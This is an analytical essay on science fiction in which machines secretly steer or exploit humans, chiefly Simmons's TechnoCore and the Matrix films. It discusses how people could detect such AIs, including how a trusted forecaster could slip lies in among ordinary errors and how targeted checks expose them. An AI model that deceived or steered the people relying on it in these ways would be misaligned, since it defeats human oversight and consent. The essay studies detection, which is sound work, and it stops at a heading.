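# Hidden exploitation of humans by AI in science fiction, and how it could be told from real non-interference

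## The stories and the question they raise

In some science fiction, a civilisation of machines uses humans who believe they run their own lives. The humans hold jobs, raise children and choose governments. They may live openly alongside the machines, or almost none of them may know that the machines exist. Either way, the machines take something from them without their knowledge or consent. Dan Simmons's four Hyperion Cantos novels and Lana and Lilly Wachowski's Matrix films use this premise.

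Both stories raise a question that a thoughtful character could ask before any rebel reveals the answer. If machines more capable than humans exist and appear to leave human affairs alone, how could anyone tell whether they really do? Both plots depend on the answer, so the discussion below gives away both endings.

Simmons and the Wachowskis decided what is true in their worlds, so neither story is evidence about how real machines behave. The stories are still useful as worked examples, because a reader can look up the truth and then ask whether anyone living in those worlds could have found it out.

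### The two cases

Simmons taught elementary school before he wrote full time, and he first told the Hyperion story to his pupils in daily instalments after lunch, according to his obituary at Dignity Memorial. The novels are *Hyperion* (1989), *The Fall of Hyperion* (1990), *Endymion* (1996) and *The Rise of Endymion* (1997). The Portalist's *Remembering Dan Simmons* (2026) reported that he died on 21 February 2026, at 77, after a stroke.

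Long after the loss of Old Earth, a human government called the Hegemony rules more than two hundred worlds. It depends on farcasters, portals for instant travel. The TechnoCore, a civilisation of AIs formally independent of humans, supplies and runs the portals and appears to be a partner. According to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's entry *Simmons, Dan*, the AIs actually run the empire from inside the portal network, and according to *The Fall of Hyperion*, they also draw on the brains of the humans who use it. The Hegemony's leader has the network destroyed, and the Hegemony falls. Almost three centuries later, the Core is back, behind a revived Catholic Church whose members wear the cruciform, a cross-shaped organism that resurrects its carrier and serves the Core. Aenea, a messiah whose blood gives those who drink it a way out, lets the Church martyr her. Throughout, the Ousters,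 another people, live outside the Hegemony and without the Core's technology.

The Wachowskis wrote and directed *The Matrix* (1999) and its sequels *The Matrix Reloaded* and *The Matrix Revolutions* (both 2003). *The Animatrix*, a set of animated shorts, also came out in 2003, and Lana Wachowski directed a fourth film, *The Matrix Resurrections*, in 2021. Thomas Anderson, a programmer whom other hackers know as Neo, believes he lives in 1999, but the year is closer to 2199. Humans lost a war against intelligent machines and blackened the sky to cut off the machines' solar power. The machines now grow people in pods and farm them "as living batteries" (The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction, *Matrix, The*). They keep the captives quiet with the Matrix, a shared simulation of the late twentieth century. A few free people, who hold out in an underground city called Zion, wake Neo. He learns to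 bend the simulation's rules, and the third film ends with his death and a truce between Zion and the machines.

Citizens of the Hegemony know that the Core exists and use its products every day, but they are wrong about the terms of their relationship with it. People in the Matrix do not know that the machines exist.

### Leaving alone, steering and taking

Non-interference means that an AI leaves humans alone, neither steering their affairs nor taking anything from them. It can fail in two ways. Under disguised management, an AI steers what humans do or choose while they believe they decide for themselves. Under hidden extraction, an AI takes something useful from humans, such as energy, computation or labour, without their knowledge.

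Disguised management can happen without any extraction. For example, a farming valley of a few thousand people might get its weather forecasts from a machine, through small earpieces that everyone wears day and night because storms come up fast. The machine skews its forecasts. Whenever the council is about to survey a road over the pass, the machine predicts a week of hail, and the council puts the survey off. This goes on for forty years, and the farmers think they have had bad luck with the weather. The machine gets no energy, work or computation from anyone. It blocks the road because it believes the people are better off without one.

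In a variation on this example, the machine makes its forecasts as accurate as it can, and the valley is free to build its road or not. But while the wearers sleep, the earpieces use a little of each brain to run the machine's calculations. The wearers wake up rested. The machine extracts something from them without steering them, since they would have worn the earpieces anyway because of the storms, and nobody sows, marries or votes differently as a result of the extraction.

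An inspector who checked the council's decisions for outside influence would catch the forecaster that shades its reports but miss the one that taps brains. An inspector who took apart an earpiece would catch the one that taps brains but miss the other. A clean result from one inspection is therefore no evidence about the other, and non-interference requires both to be clean.

Extraction and steering are harder to keep separate than they look in the example. If a doctor in the tapped valley suggests that people take their earpieces out at night, the machine has to either accept losing its supply or influence their decision. Extraction therefore gives the machine a motive to steer people, while steering creates no comparable need to extract. This is probably why the stories tend to combine the two. The Core draws on human brains and also runs the government whose citizens supply them. The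 machines of *The Matrix* simulate an entire civilisation to keep the bodies in the pods still.

### Secret owners before the machines

The suspicion that somebody owns the human race is older than the computer. Charles Fort (1874–1932) was an American journalist who collected reports of unexplained events, such as fish and frogs falling from the sky. In *The Book of the Damned* (1919), he asked why visitors from other worlds, if there are any, never come here openly. He compared humans to farm animals, asking whether people would educate pigs, geese and cattle if they could, and whether it would be wise to open diplomatic relations with a hen that is already laying, and concluded, "I think we're property."

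In Fort's account, other worlds once fought over the Earth, one party won it by force or bought it from earlier owners with some equivalent of beads, and everyone else has been warned off. A few humans have perhaps known this for ages and lead the rest on the owner's instructions, as a belled sheep leads a flock. Fort declined to discuss what the owner gets out of it, beyond suspecting that humans are useful somehow. He put establishing ownership first ("First find out that they are owned") and finding the reason for it second.

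It is hard to say how seriously Fort meant any of this. According to the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's entry *Fort, Charles*, he knew that much of his data was doubtful, kept his theories whimsical and called *The Book of the Damned* itself fiction. In the chapter that contains the property remark, he allows that what people call evidence of one thing may be just as good evidence of something else. So he offers no reason to believe in the owner, but he does raise an uncomfortable point about silence. A lack of contact fits a well-run farm as well as it fits a world that its neighbours leave alone.

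Pulp writers picked up the idea quickly. Edmond Hamilton's "The Earth-Owners" appeared in *Weird Tales* in 1931, and The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction counts it among the first stories in which aliens in disguise already manipulate the Earth. The fullest treatment came from the English writer Eric Frank Russell (1905–1978), whose first novel, *Sinister Barrier*, led the first issue of the magazine *Unknown* in March 1939. Russell took his plot directly from Fort's sentence and credited Fort in a foreword to the 1948 edition (quoted in Franson, 2002).

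The novel opens with a professor in Stockholm who reflects that "swift death awaits the first cow that leads a revolt against milking". He dies within minutes, apparently of heart failure. Other scientists who try to reproduce his results die too. Bill Graham, a government liaison officer, works out that the scientists had been treating themselves with iodine, methylene blue and mescal to widen the range of their sight. The barrier of the title is the limit of human vision, which covers one octave of an electromagnetic scale of more than sixty. The Vitons, floating creatures of energy that feed on human pain and anguish, are invisible because they lie beyond that limit.

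Fort gave no motive for the owner, and Russell supplies one. He also ties steering closely to extraction. According to Fancyclopedia's *Eric Frank Russell*, the Vitons control people to get the most emotion out of them, and wars help increase the yield. Once enough people can see them, the Vitons stop herding humans and start exterminating them. Graham's side finds a weapon in time, and Graham celebrates that people can at last have their emotions for themselves.

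The book has aged badly. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's entry *Russell, Eric Frank* points to its racism, since all nonwhite peoples are especially open to Viton brainwashing and an Asian invasion of America drives the later plot. Black Gate's *Are Some “Classics” Best Neglected?* calls the prose awful and notes that Russell uses the Vitons to explain practically every mysterious event in history. A theory that can explain any oddity gains very little support from any particular one. Within the story, Graham's case is rescued by the eye treatment, which other people can repeat to check whether they see Vitons.

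Stories about hidden owners who exploit humanity belong to a wider theme, which the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction covers in its entry *Secret Masters*, where a small hidden group, or one individual, controls the world. Some of these masters mean well, and critics then often call them secret guardians. The Second Foundation in Isaac Asimov's novels, a concealed body that guides galactic history for everyone's good, is a fairly pure example. Good intentions may not last. In C. M. Kornbluth's "The Marching Morons" (1951), an intelligent few who have long tended a vast and helpless population decide to kill it. William Tenn's "The Servant Problem" (1955) makes a joke of the theme by putting another secret power behind every secret power, without end. The same possibility is a serious problem for anyone investigating hidden control, because finding one master never rules out another. Simmons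 treats the idea seriously in the Hyperion books, where the manipulators of the first two turn out, in the last two, to be part of someone else's larger scheme.

Robert Heinlein's "They" (1941) comes closer to *The Matrix*. Its narrator suspects that his wife, his doctor and everyone else are actors on a set built to deceive him. In *Robert A. Heinlein*, Delahoyde mentions the moment when the narrator catches the stagehands making a mistake.

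After the Second World War, writers began to reveal in such stories that an apparent parasite and its host both benefited from their relationship, according to *The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction*'s entry *Parasitism and Symbiosis*. Simmons later subverted this pattern deliberately in *Hyperion*, where the cruciform brings its carriers back from the dead, but they lose some of their intelligence with each revival.

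### When humans built the owner

Almost all of these older masters are aliens or other humans. An AI does appear in Algis Budrys's *Michaelmas* (1977), but as the assistant of the man who more or less runs the world. If the master is a machine, an investigator has different evidence to work with.

For one thing, the machine has a known beginning. One of Russell's scientists thinks that the Vitons may have been around for thousands of years, in which case no human record describes life without them. A society that built its own machines once lived without them. Its engineers knew, at least at the start, what the machines ran on and what they were for, so the question of what such a machine could want from people isn't pure guesswork. This advantage fades. The Core has had centuries to redesign itself, and in a simulation the machines control the historical record.

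People can also invite the exploiting machine in. Russell's Vitons have to hide beyond the visible spectrum because no one invited them. The Core has no need to hide, since it supplies a service that people want and can take what it takes through that service. Someone investigating the Core would therefore learn more by taking a farcaster apart than by searching the Hegemony for an intruder. The machines of *The Matrix* stay out of sight, as the Vitons do, but they hide behind a simulation that supplies everything their captives perceive. The iodine treatment that reveals Vitons would not help these captives, because the eyes it treated would be part of the simulation.

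The stories also differ in whether humans once owned their exploiter. Fort's proprietor owns humans through conquest or purchase, and humans never had any claim on it. A machine that humans built began as their property, and in *The Matrix* the machines fought their makers before farming them. That history may give the machines a grievance that a Viton could not claim, though whether it would make the farming any fairer is a separate question.

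### The order of the checks

Fort wanted proof of ownership first and motives later. With a machine, it makes more sense to start with what it stands to gain, because a plausible gain gives an investigator somewhere to look. On the face of it, the energy farms of *The Matrix* offer a less plausible gain than the Core's use of brains. An investigator can then ask what people depend on the machines for. If the machines supply the means of travel, medicine or perception, they could use it to steer people or take something from them, whether or not they do.

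Exploitation means taking unfair advantage of someone, which is possible even when that person gains. If the search turns something up, the machines may reply that everyone is better off, and they could well be right. Farcasters are a marvel, and the cruciform brings its carriers back to life. Somebody would still have to decide whether those benefits excuse the machines' use of people.

People can also test for interference directly, instead of inferring it, by refusing the machines' services, moving out of their reach or rebelling. If nothing stops them, that is some evidence of non-interference. The Ousters have apparently moved out of reach. Zion seems to have done so too, until the sequels reveal that the machines allow for it in their plans, so an apparent escape also needs checking.

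All of this rests on evidence of uneven quality, such as glitches, bodies in pods and a defector's testimony. A capable machine might have planted or altered any of it, so an investigator has to ask how far to trust each kind of evidence when the machine may control it. Even a perfect investigation could not rule out a machine that was able to interfere whenever it liked but had never done so. Philosophers use the word "domination" for being subject to another's unchecked power to interfere, whether or not that power is used. A society in that position could search its whole history and find no evidence of interference.

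## Working out what the machines gain

To find out what machines gain from people, an investigator can list what the machines put in and what they get back. If they put in more than they get back, either the list is missing something or the supposed motive is wrong. *The Matrix* is a good case to practise on because one of its characters states the motive and gives a number.

### Morpheus's explanation

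Morpheus, the captain of a Zion ship, explains the farms to Neo soon after freeing him. In the transcript in Scraps from the Loft's *The Matrix (1999)*, he warns that his people have only "bits and pieces of information". They don't know who started the war, only that humans blackened the sky. He says a human body generates more bioelectricity than a 120-volt battery and over 25,000 BTU of heat, which, combined with "a form of fusion", gives the machines all the energy they will ever need. He says they grow people in endless fields, liquefy the dead and feed them to the living through tubes. Morpheus refused to believe this until he saw the fields himself.

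Other characters talk the same way. Switch, a member of his crew, calls Neo "coppertop", after a brand of battery. Cypher, who betrays the crew, asks Agent Smith to have his body put back into a power plant. Smith, a program that polices the simulation and presumably knows what the pods are for, doesn't correct him. Smith also mentions that "entire crops were lost" when an early version of the simulation failed, but the word "crops" would fit any use the machines had for humans.

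"The Second Renaissance", a two-part short in *The Animatrix*, tells the history. Humans drive out their machines, which found a nation of their own. Its economy outgrows those of the human nations, which attack it and later block out the sun. According to The Matrix 101, a guide to the films, the machines experimented on war casualties and learned that the body's bioelectric, thermal and kinetic energy could be a renewable supply. After winning the war, they demanded that the humans hand over their flesh.

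How much this account adds to Morpheus's word depends on who is narrating. Matrix Wiki describes the short as a file from Zion's own archives, in which case Zion may be repeating what Morpheus already believes. Matrix Resolutions, a fan site, argues that the account favours the machines too much for humans to have written it alone and that the narrator must be a machine. A machine would know the real purpose of the pods but would also have reasons to slant the account.

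### The sums

A BTU, or British thermal unit, is the heat needed to warm a pound of water by one degree Fahrenheit, about 1,055 joules. Morpheus's 25,000 BTU is about 26 million joules (26 MJ). Wheeler (2017) points out in *Why are Humans used as Batteries (a power source) in the Matrix?* that a BTU measures energy, while power is energy per unit of time. Morpheus doesn't say over what period. If he means per hour, each captive gives off about 7,300 watts, as much as several electric heaters. If he means per day, the 26 MJ is spread over 86,400 seconds, which is about 305 watts.

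Even as a daily figure, 25,000 BTU is too high. Someone who eats 2,000 kilocalories a day takes in about 8.4 MJ, an average of 97 watts. If that person lies still and neither gains nor loses weight, practically all of it leaves the body as heat. Other estimates are similar. Dedoimedo (2026), a technology site, uses 100 to 120 watts for a person at rest. Wheeler quotes the writer Kevin Carr's estimate of 6,000 to 10,000 BTU a day, or 73 to 122 watts. Ward, in *Humans as batteries, as in The Matrix... probably not gonna happen*, estimates that a 185-pound person in the pod would burn about 1,350 kilocalories a day, or 65 watts. To give off 25,000 BTU a day, a captive would have to take in about 6,300 kilocalories.

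Bioelectricity doesn't add to the 97 watts. Nerves and muscles also run on food, so any electricity the machines draw from them is already included in that figure. The comparison with a 120-volt battery doesn't show how much energy a body can deliver, since that doesn't depend on voltage alone.

Heat is also hard to use. To turn it into motion or electricity, the machines need an engine that lets heat flow from something warm to something cooler, and physics limits the share that any such engine can convert. The limit is one minus the ratio of the cold temperature to the hot one, both measured in kelvin, that is, from absolute zero. A body at 37 °C is at about 310 K, and a room at 20 °C is at about 293 K:

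1 − 293/310 ≈ 0.055

So a perfect engine could convert at most 5.5% of the 97 watts, or about 5 watts per person, and a real engine would convert less. Dedoimedo adds that a naked body at rest needs surroundings of about 27 °C, which lowers the limit to roughly 3 watts. A planet without sunlight could be much colder, which would raise the limit. But even at −40 °C the limit is only about 25%, or 24 watts, and the machines would have to insulate their captives to keep them alive.

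Ten billion captives at 5 watts each would supply 50 gigawatts, about as much as thirty of today's largest nuclear reactors. But the machines also have to feed the captives. Each captive takes in 97 watts as food and gives back 5, so the machines lose 92 watts on each one, not counting the energy needed to run the pumps, build the pods and simulate the world.

The machines can't close the gap by feeding the dead to the living. Brotherton (2009), an astronomer and science fiction writer, points out that in a steady population each person can eat only one other person in a lifetime. He allows 100 pounds of meat per body. At a fairly generous 2,000 kilocalories per kilogram, that feeds one person for about six weeks, and the machines have to get the rest of that person's food elsewhere.

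Without sunlight, the machines could grow crops under lamps. Plants store only a few percent of the light that reaches them. At 2%, the lamps would have to deliver almost 5,000 watts of light for every captive. A chemical plant might make nutrients more efficiently, but the nutrients would still contain no more energy than the machines put in. The machines would get more power by burning the food than by feeding it to captives. A power station that converted a third of the food's energy into electricity would yield about 32 watts from one captive's food, six times as much as a perfect engine running on the body heat of the person who ate it.

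A human body adds no energy to the food it eats. It turns food that would burn well into lukewarm heat that has little use, so the farm loses energy however well the machines build it.

Characters who do these sums might be relying on false physics, because most of the people Morpheus frees learned the subject in the simulation, from textbooks that the machines supplied. Mouse, another member of his crew, raises a similar doubt over breakfast when he wonders how the machines knew what Tasty Wheat, a cereal, tasted like, and whether they got it wrong. The central measurement is easy to repeat outside the simulation. Someone on the ship can weigh a sleeper's food, burn an equal portion to see how much heat it holds, and measure how fast the sleeper warms a tub of water.

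### Repairing the account

The simplest repair uses Morpheus's remark about fusion. If the machines have fusion, they can light the crops, feed the captives and run everything else. Brotherton suspects that somebody noticed the energy problem and added the phrase as a patch. With fusion the energy adds up, but the power then comes from fusion and the humans use some of it up. Ward suggests two alternatives, towers that rise above the clouds or ordinary nuclear power. The machines could presumably use underground heat as well, since one of Zion's citizens tells Neo that the city lies deep underground because it is still warm there.

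Any better motive also has to explain why the machines use humans. If they wanted warm bodies, they could farm cows in a simulated meadow, a setup that We Got This Covered's *‘The Matrix’ Theory Suggests That The Machines Had Good Intentions* calls the "Mootrix", and cows would presumably be less likely to rebel.

The most popular candidate is computation. In *Why do the machines need humans?*, the screenwriter August (2009) proposes that the machines use people as organic processors. In August's replacement speech, Morpheus explains that the human brain is slow and imperfect but can imagine and create, which silicon can't. The energy objection doesn't apply here, because every computer takes in electricity and gives off heat, and its owner accepts the loss to get the results. By Ward's figures, the brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy, so the machines would be using 97 watts to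 run a processor of about 19 watts. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what else they could build.

tjards, a blogger who rejects the battery theory, also doubts the processor theory, because the Matrix itself must take a great deal of computing to run. The machines would have to get more computing out of the brains than they use to run the simulation. Brains are also already busy, and running someone else's calculations on one might be as difficult as building an artificial brain. These objections don't rule out the processor theory. But there is no agreed figure for how much computing a brain could contribute, so nobody can test the theory the way the heat calculation tests the battery theory.

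Instead, tjards proposes that the machines need fresh data. He cites a 2024 paper in *Nature* which found that AI models degrade when trained repeatedly on the models' own output, and he suggests that the minds of the film's machines would decay in the same way without new human experience to learn from. This would explain the simulation, because machines that wanted data would need their captives to lead something like real lives, while machines that wanted heat would care what their captives thought only to keep them quiet. Nothing in the first film supports the idea, though.

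Other repairs look for a reason to keep humans that doesn't depend on how much they produce. Wheeler's is the most detailed, and it explains why machines with fusion would keep a farm that loses energy. In *The Matrix Revolutions*, a program called Rama-Kandra explains that every program must have a purpose or face deletion, and that his daughter has none. Wheeler guesses that the machines applied the same rule to the humans they conquered. Some machines sympathised with humans, so killing billions of purposeless prisoners might have started a civil war. Generating power gave every prisoner a purpose, however unskilled, and the simulation made a prison that few would try to leave. Wheeler thinks the machines were also desperate for power after the humans darkened the sky and may have started the farm as a quick fix, which is doubtful because the farm loses energy. By his account, they could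 almost certainly run on fusion alone but kept the farm because it solved several problems and was a compromise that machines on both sides could accept. Wheeler admits that the Wachowskis may not have had this in mind, and the film doesn't extend the rule from deleting programs to killing humans, as he does.

Other theories are simpler. We Got This Covered reports a fan theory that the Matrix is a digital wildlife reserve for the last humans, and Screen Rant discusses the idea that the machines want to understand their creators. A LessWrong post, *Lana Wachowski is doing a new Matrix movie*, imagines that someone once gave the machines the goal of ensuring that a large human population always exists, and that they still follow it literally. All three theories are hard to reconcile with *The Matrix Resurrections*, in which the machines still care enough about energy to raise their yields.

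If one of these theories were right, the machines would be taking little of value from anyone, and the Matrix would be mainly a case of disguised management. The machines would still be far from leaving the captives alone, because they would decide what the captives see. Someone looking only for hidden extraction would find a minor part of what the machines do.

Or perhaps Morpheus is wrong. Game Rant points out that no living human could know first-hand what happened in the war, and suggests that batteries are Zion's best guess. The guess would be easy to make, because Morpheus saw bodies in pods, with tubes going in and the dead being fed to the living. What he saw would also fit a computing centre or a prison. This reading requires no new facts about the machines, but it doesn't explain Smith's silence about the power plant, the history in *The Animatrix* if a machine is the narrator,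 or what the machines are doing with all those people.

### The story of the lost first draft

A rumour about the processor theory holds that the Wachowskis wrote in an early script that the machines used human brains for computing, and that the studio had them change it to batteries because it worried audiences wouldn't follow. LessWrong's post presents this as fact. Game Rant claims that the Wachowskis "have said" they planned a neural network, but it gives no interview or date, and it treats the studio's reason as a rumour. Wheeler calls the whole story a persistent rumour, and tjards calls the studio's part in it internet lore. None of them quotes a draft of the script.

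When the film came out, its cinematographer, Bill Pope, explained that the machines put people in pods and use them "as batteries", drawing off the BTUs they produce. Probst (1999) interviewed him and Lana Wachowski for *The Matrix*, an article in *American Cinematographer*'s April 1999 issue. Wachowski recalled that hardly anybody in Hollywood understood the script and that people found it too complicated and dense. She was talking about the whole script and mentioned no change to what the machines want. Retellings could easily have turned her complaint into a story about a studio simplifying the pods, but that is a guess too.

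The studio does seem to have changed something else. In an early draft, Switch was one sex inside the Matrix and another outside it. /Film's *The Meaning Of The Matrix Was Much More Direct In Early Drafts* quotes Keanu Reeves, who played Neo, recalling that draft and saying he thinks the studio wasn't ready for it. His account makes it more believable that the studio would interfere with the script, but the processor story has no such witness. WhatCulture's *The Matrix* counts fourteen drafts over five and a half years, so an abandoned version could easily have existed, although the same list says the core of the story stayed the same throughout. August presented processors in 2009 as his own fix and mentioned no earlier script, but he may just not have heard the rumour.

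The rival view is that the Wachowskis always meant the humans to be batteries, and that fans got the idea of humans as processors from "Goliath", a short story by Neil Gaiman. Matrix Resolutions' *Matrix Comics* summarises its plot. The narrator, a seven-foot bookkeeper in London, sees the world melt around him. A man in horn-rimmed spectacles tells him that a missile has hit the central processing unit, which consists of 200,000 people wired in parallel. Aliens are attacking the Earth, and the machines run the simulation at high speed to work out a response, so that ten years of the narrator's life pass in 37 minutes.

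He later tells his girlfriend that they are both hanging somewhere, plugged in as processors or "just cheap memory chips", and dreaming with the small part of their brains that the machines leave free. She moves out the following weekend. The machines turn out to have designed him to fly a one-man spacecraft against the aliens. He destroys their ship and learns that nobody planned for his return, so he asks to spend his last 57 minutes back in the simulation, and the machines agree.

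The story put the idea in front of fans as part of the film's online publicity, according to The Independent's *Fragile Things, by Neil Gaiman*, a review of the collection that reprints the story. Author Wars' *Goliath* dates it to 1998. Dynamic Subspace's *Neil Gaiman’s “Goliath”* says Gaiman wrote it for the film's official website after reading the script. If that script had batteries in it, the processors are probably his own idea, but if it had processors, he took them from the Wachowskis and the rumour is true. Matrix Resolutions guesses that the speech to the girlfriend may be close to what the Wachowskis first meant Morpheus to say.

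A dated draft or a clear statement from either Wachowski or Gaiman would mostly settle the matter. Such a statement may exist, since Slaughter Free America's *Animals in The Matrix* mentions a 1999 online chat in which the Wachowskis answered a question about what had happened to the animals. Until someone produces a draft or statement, the claims that the Wachowskis first wrote the humans as processors and that the idea began with Gaiman remain unproven. I suspect many people believe the rumour because it makes the film more sensible, but that isn't evidence that it's true.

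### What a failed explanation leaves open

Suppose an engineer in Zion proves by calculation that the farm can't be a source of power. She has refuted one explanation of the pods, but they still need explaining. If anything, her result should make her more curious, because the machines are putting a lot of resources into something that doesn't provide the power Morpheus thinks it does. Ward concludes from the same calculation that the machines must have wanted humans alive "for one reason or another". That seems right, but the reason may be an old rule or a badly chosen goal, and it may not benefit the machines at all.

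If the engineer had accepted Morpheus's explanation, she might have planned the war around it. Zion could try to cut off the machines' supply of bodies, or offer them a better power plant in exchange for the prisoners. Either plan might work if the machines need electricity. If they want computation or data, they would have little use for the power plant, and if they keep humans because of a law, they might have no authority to trade the prisoners.

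Such capable machines could still want something from humans. They can build better engines than a human body and perhaps better computers than a human brain, but a better replacement isn't necessarily worth building when humans are already there and adequate. Some possible uses also don't depend on how well humans perform. The machines might want to study humans, or have to keep them alive by law. So machines that seem to leave humans alone may not really be doing so.

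Even the energy result holds only if the machines have to supply the food. Wheeler mentions a device from the University of Colorado Boulder that turns body heat into enough electricity to power a watch. If the forecasting machine in the farming valley built something similar into its earpieces, it would collect a tiny amount of power from each farmer. Nearly all of that power would be a net gain, because the farmers grow their own food and would eat it anyway. The farm in *The Matrix* fails because the machines have to feed their captives. The Core doesn't have that problem, since the humans whose brains it uses feed themselves and come to its portals by choice.

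## Examining the technology people depend on

By the time of *Hyperion*, people have arranged their whole civilisation around the Core's portals. An investigator can judge how vulnerable this makes them by asking, for each system that daily life depends on, who can build, inspect and repair it, and who can do without it.

### A civilisation built on portals

Chachra (2024), in *VURT YOUR ENTHUSIASM (8)*, compares the citizens' daily farcaster trips to work or to see friends with taking the subway across town. The rich have houses that each span several planets. Martin Silenus, a poet who has written a bestseller, owns a home with 38 rooms on 36 worlds, connected by doorways that are portals. Its bathroom is a raft on the open sea of a planet called Mare Infinitus.

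Trade and government work the same way. People who can fetch food from another planet in one step have little reason to grow their own. The government can run two hundred worlds from Tau Ceti Center because its officials and troops can reach them instantly. Citizens hold political meetings in the All Thing, a forum on the datasphere, which is the descendant of the internet.

Besides the portals, the Core operates the fatline, which carries messages faster than light, according to Webb (2019), in *The Hyperion Cantos by Dan Simmons*. Humans do some of the work on the portals. In *Hyperion*, a former governor known only as the Consul tells how his grandfather, Merin Aspic, served on a ship that carried a portal to the ocean world of Maui-Covenant. But people can put a portal together without knowing how to make one from scratch. Ummon, one of the Core's AIs, later says that the Core enslaved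 people with "devices you could neither build nor understand", quoted by Auramo (2013), in *Liminal Monster and the Conflict Between Human and Machine*.

The Core doesn't have to force the network on anyone, because the Hegemony does. Some of Maui-Covenant's islanders rebel against the portal, and the Hegemony's forces crush them. The portal gives the islanders access to every other world, but it also brings tourists and extractive industry, which overrun their own.

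The Hegemony's strategists worry about an enemy seizing one of the portals, although their supplier already runs all of them. A passage from the prologue of *Hyperion*, quoted by SuperSummary, describes the worst case, in which the Ousters capture a farcaster and use it to break into the rest of the network.

### The drive that humans developed

Human scientists developed the Hawking drive, which moves ships faster than light and carried the refugees from Old Earth to their new worlds. It's a poor substitute for a farcaster, and most people would step through a portal instead if they could, because months pass on board a ship while years pass at home. Merin falls in love with Siri, an islander, and on each visit he finds her years older, though he has hardly aged. When he arrives for the eighth time, she has died of old age.

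The advantage of the Hawking drive is that human engineers can take it apart, teach apprentices how it works and build another. It also keeps working without the Core. At the end of *The Fall of Hyperion*, with the portals gone, the Consul sets off in his own ship to find out what has happened to the other worlds. Hardly anyone else could make the trip, because only a few thousand people own a private starship. The Hegemony still knows how to build ships, but it doesn't have enough of them when the portals close.

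In *Endymion*, the Core supplies a ship that can cross human space almost instantly, but its drive kills everyone on board. Only passengers who wear a cruciform can use it, because the cruciform resurrects them on arrival. An inspector who approved the drive and the cruciform separately would miss that each gives people a reason to rely on the other.

### Forecasts that are nearly always right

The Core's AIs also advise the government, and their forecasts guide policy. According to Shmoop's *The TechnoCore*, a study guide, the Core can predict 98.9995% of human events up to 200 years ahead. A leader would need an excellent reason to overrule such accurate forecasts.

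Such a record also makes it easier to lie. Suppose the government receives 1,000 forecasts a year, and honest ones fail 1% of the time. It should expect about 10 failures in an ordinary year, and anywhere from 4 to 16 would be normal. Two false forecasts could be enough for the Core's purposes if one of them is about a war. They would raise the expected total only to 12, which is within the normal range, so nobody would notice.

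A better test is to check which forecasts fail. Suppose that 20 of the 1,000 concern something the Core cares about. Honest error would cause three or more of those 20 to fail in only about one year in a thousand, so three lies among them would stand out, even though they would be too few to notice in the total. The investigator has to choose the 20 before seeing the results, because anyone who chooses afterwards can find a pattern in any set of mistakes. Choosing them requires some idea of what the Core wants, which is another reason to start with motives.

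The test also needs forecasts that someone can check against what happens. Farmers whose machine predicts a week of hail can check the forecast by watching the weather. But if the Core predicts disaster unless the fleet sails, and the fleet sails, nobody learns what would have happened if it had stayed.

### What the portals hide

For most of the first two novels, nobody in the Hegemony knows where the Core is, although people meet its AIs in virtual realities. The Core occupies what The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction calls the "quantum-level interstices" of the portal network, which connects worlds through another dimension, the Void Which Binds. By building portals, the Hegemony has been building a home for the AIs that rule it.

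The Core uses passengers' brains for computation whenever they step through a portal. Billions of people travel this way, which gives it an enormous computer made of human neurons. The passengers arrive on time, feel nothing, and don't know that they have done any work.

It's hard to say how much computation this could yield, since travel is supposed to be instantaneous. If a hundred billion people make ten trips a day, and the Core gets a hundredth of a second of brain time from each trip, it gets ten billion seconds a day. A day has 86,400 seconds, so that is equivalent to about 116,000 brains working around the clock. Either the Core gets more brain time from each trip than a passenger could notice, or it goes to great lengths for a modest amount of computation.

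An investigator could look for the missing time by comparing a clock at the entrance with one at the exit. The clocks are on different planets, so comparing them requires a faster-than-light signal, and the Core also runs the fatline that would carry it.

The Core uses the borrowed brains for the Ultimate Intelligence project, an attempt to build an AI that knows everything, in effect a god. It could presumably predict the roughly 1% of human events that the Core still gets wrong. In *AIPolitics 17.5*, Saunders traces the idea to Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a Jesuit palaeontologist who thought that evolution was drawing consciousness towards a final unity he called the Omega Point. In the novels, humanity also produces a god in the distant future, and the two gods fight a war that reaches back in time.

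The AIs disagree about what should happen to humans meanwhile. According to Webb, the Volatiles want to get rid of them, the Stables want to go on living with them, and the Ultimates would make way for a negotiated new order. Shmoop instead describes the Ultimates as indifferent to humans and interested only in knowing everything. Either way, an investigator who asks what the Core intends is asking about at least three groups. The Stables might answer honestly that they wish humans no harm, even while the Volatiles plan to get rid of humans.

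In a passage quoted by Auramo, the Consul says that parts of the Core and of the early Hegemony government planned the death of Old Earth, and that they had worked out the evacuation in detail decades before. Everyone else thinks it was an accident, in which scientists let a black hole fall into the planet. If he is right, the dependence began when the Core helped make people homeless and then sold them a way to stay in touch. He is a traitor with his own conduct to justify, and the later novels show that somebody moved the planet rather than destroying it, but they don't clear the Core of the plot.

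### Gladstone cuts the network

Meina Gladstone, the Hegemony's leader, learns where the Core lives and that it is behind an invasion blamed on the Ousters. She orders the farcaster network destroyed. Warships attack the structures that keep the portals open, and the network collapses on every world at once.

People who left their families that morning, expecting to be home for dinner, are now light-years away. Chachra puts the journey back at months or even years. Cities that relied on other planets for food have only what is in their warehouses. The narrator says earlier that the Hegemony had hardly seen a mob for centuries, because its people met over comm lines instead of in the street. Now riots break out, and Gladstone lets the rioters kill her, partly as penance for what she has done to them. Soon afterwards the fatline goes dead. It too ran through the Void Which Binds, and an intelligence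 living there has shut it off. The Hegemony had also relied on a party it knew even less about than the Core.

These losses show how much people depended on the portals, not how much the Core was taking from them. The families would be just as far apart if the Core had borrowed no brains. If people had used the portals only for holidays, closing them would have disrupted only holidays, even if the Core had been taking ten times as much.

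The losses protected the Core while it was taking something, because any leader who wanted to stop it would have to wreck the Hegemony. A slower break might have killed far fewer people. Gladstone could have spent ten years building ships and planting crops, then closed the portals one region at a time. But anyone advising the government or running its communications would learn of such a programme early. She could hardly put it to a vote either, because the public debate would run over networks the Core might be monitoring.

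The Core depended on the portals too. It had made its home in them, and they were the one thing Gladstone could destroy. In the speech that Auramo quotes, Ummon compares the AIs to a slave owner on his plantation and says that they lost themselves as well as the humans. Webb's account of the first two novels ends with the Core destroyed along with the portals, but the Core survives to use people again through the cruciform. Destroying the portals ended one form of dependence but didn't change the Core's wish to use people or people's readiness to accept what it offers.

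### Roads left by the Reapers

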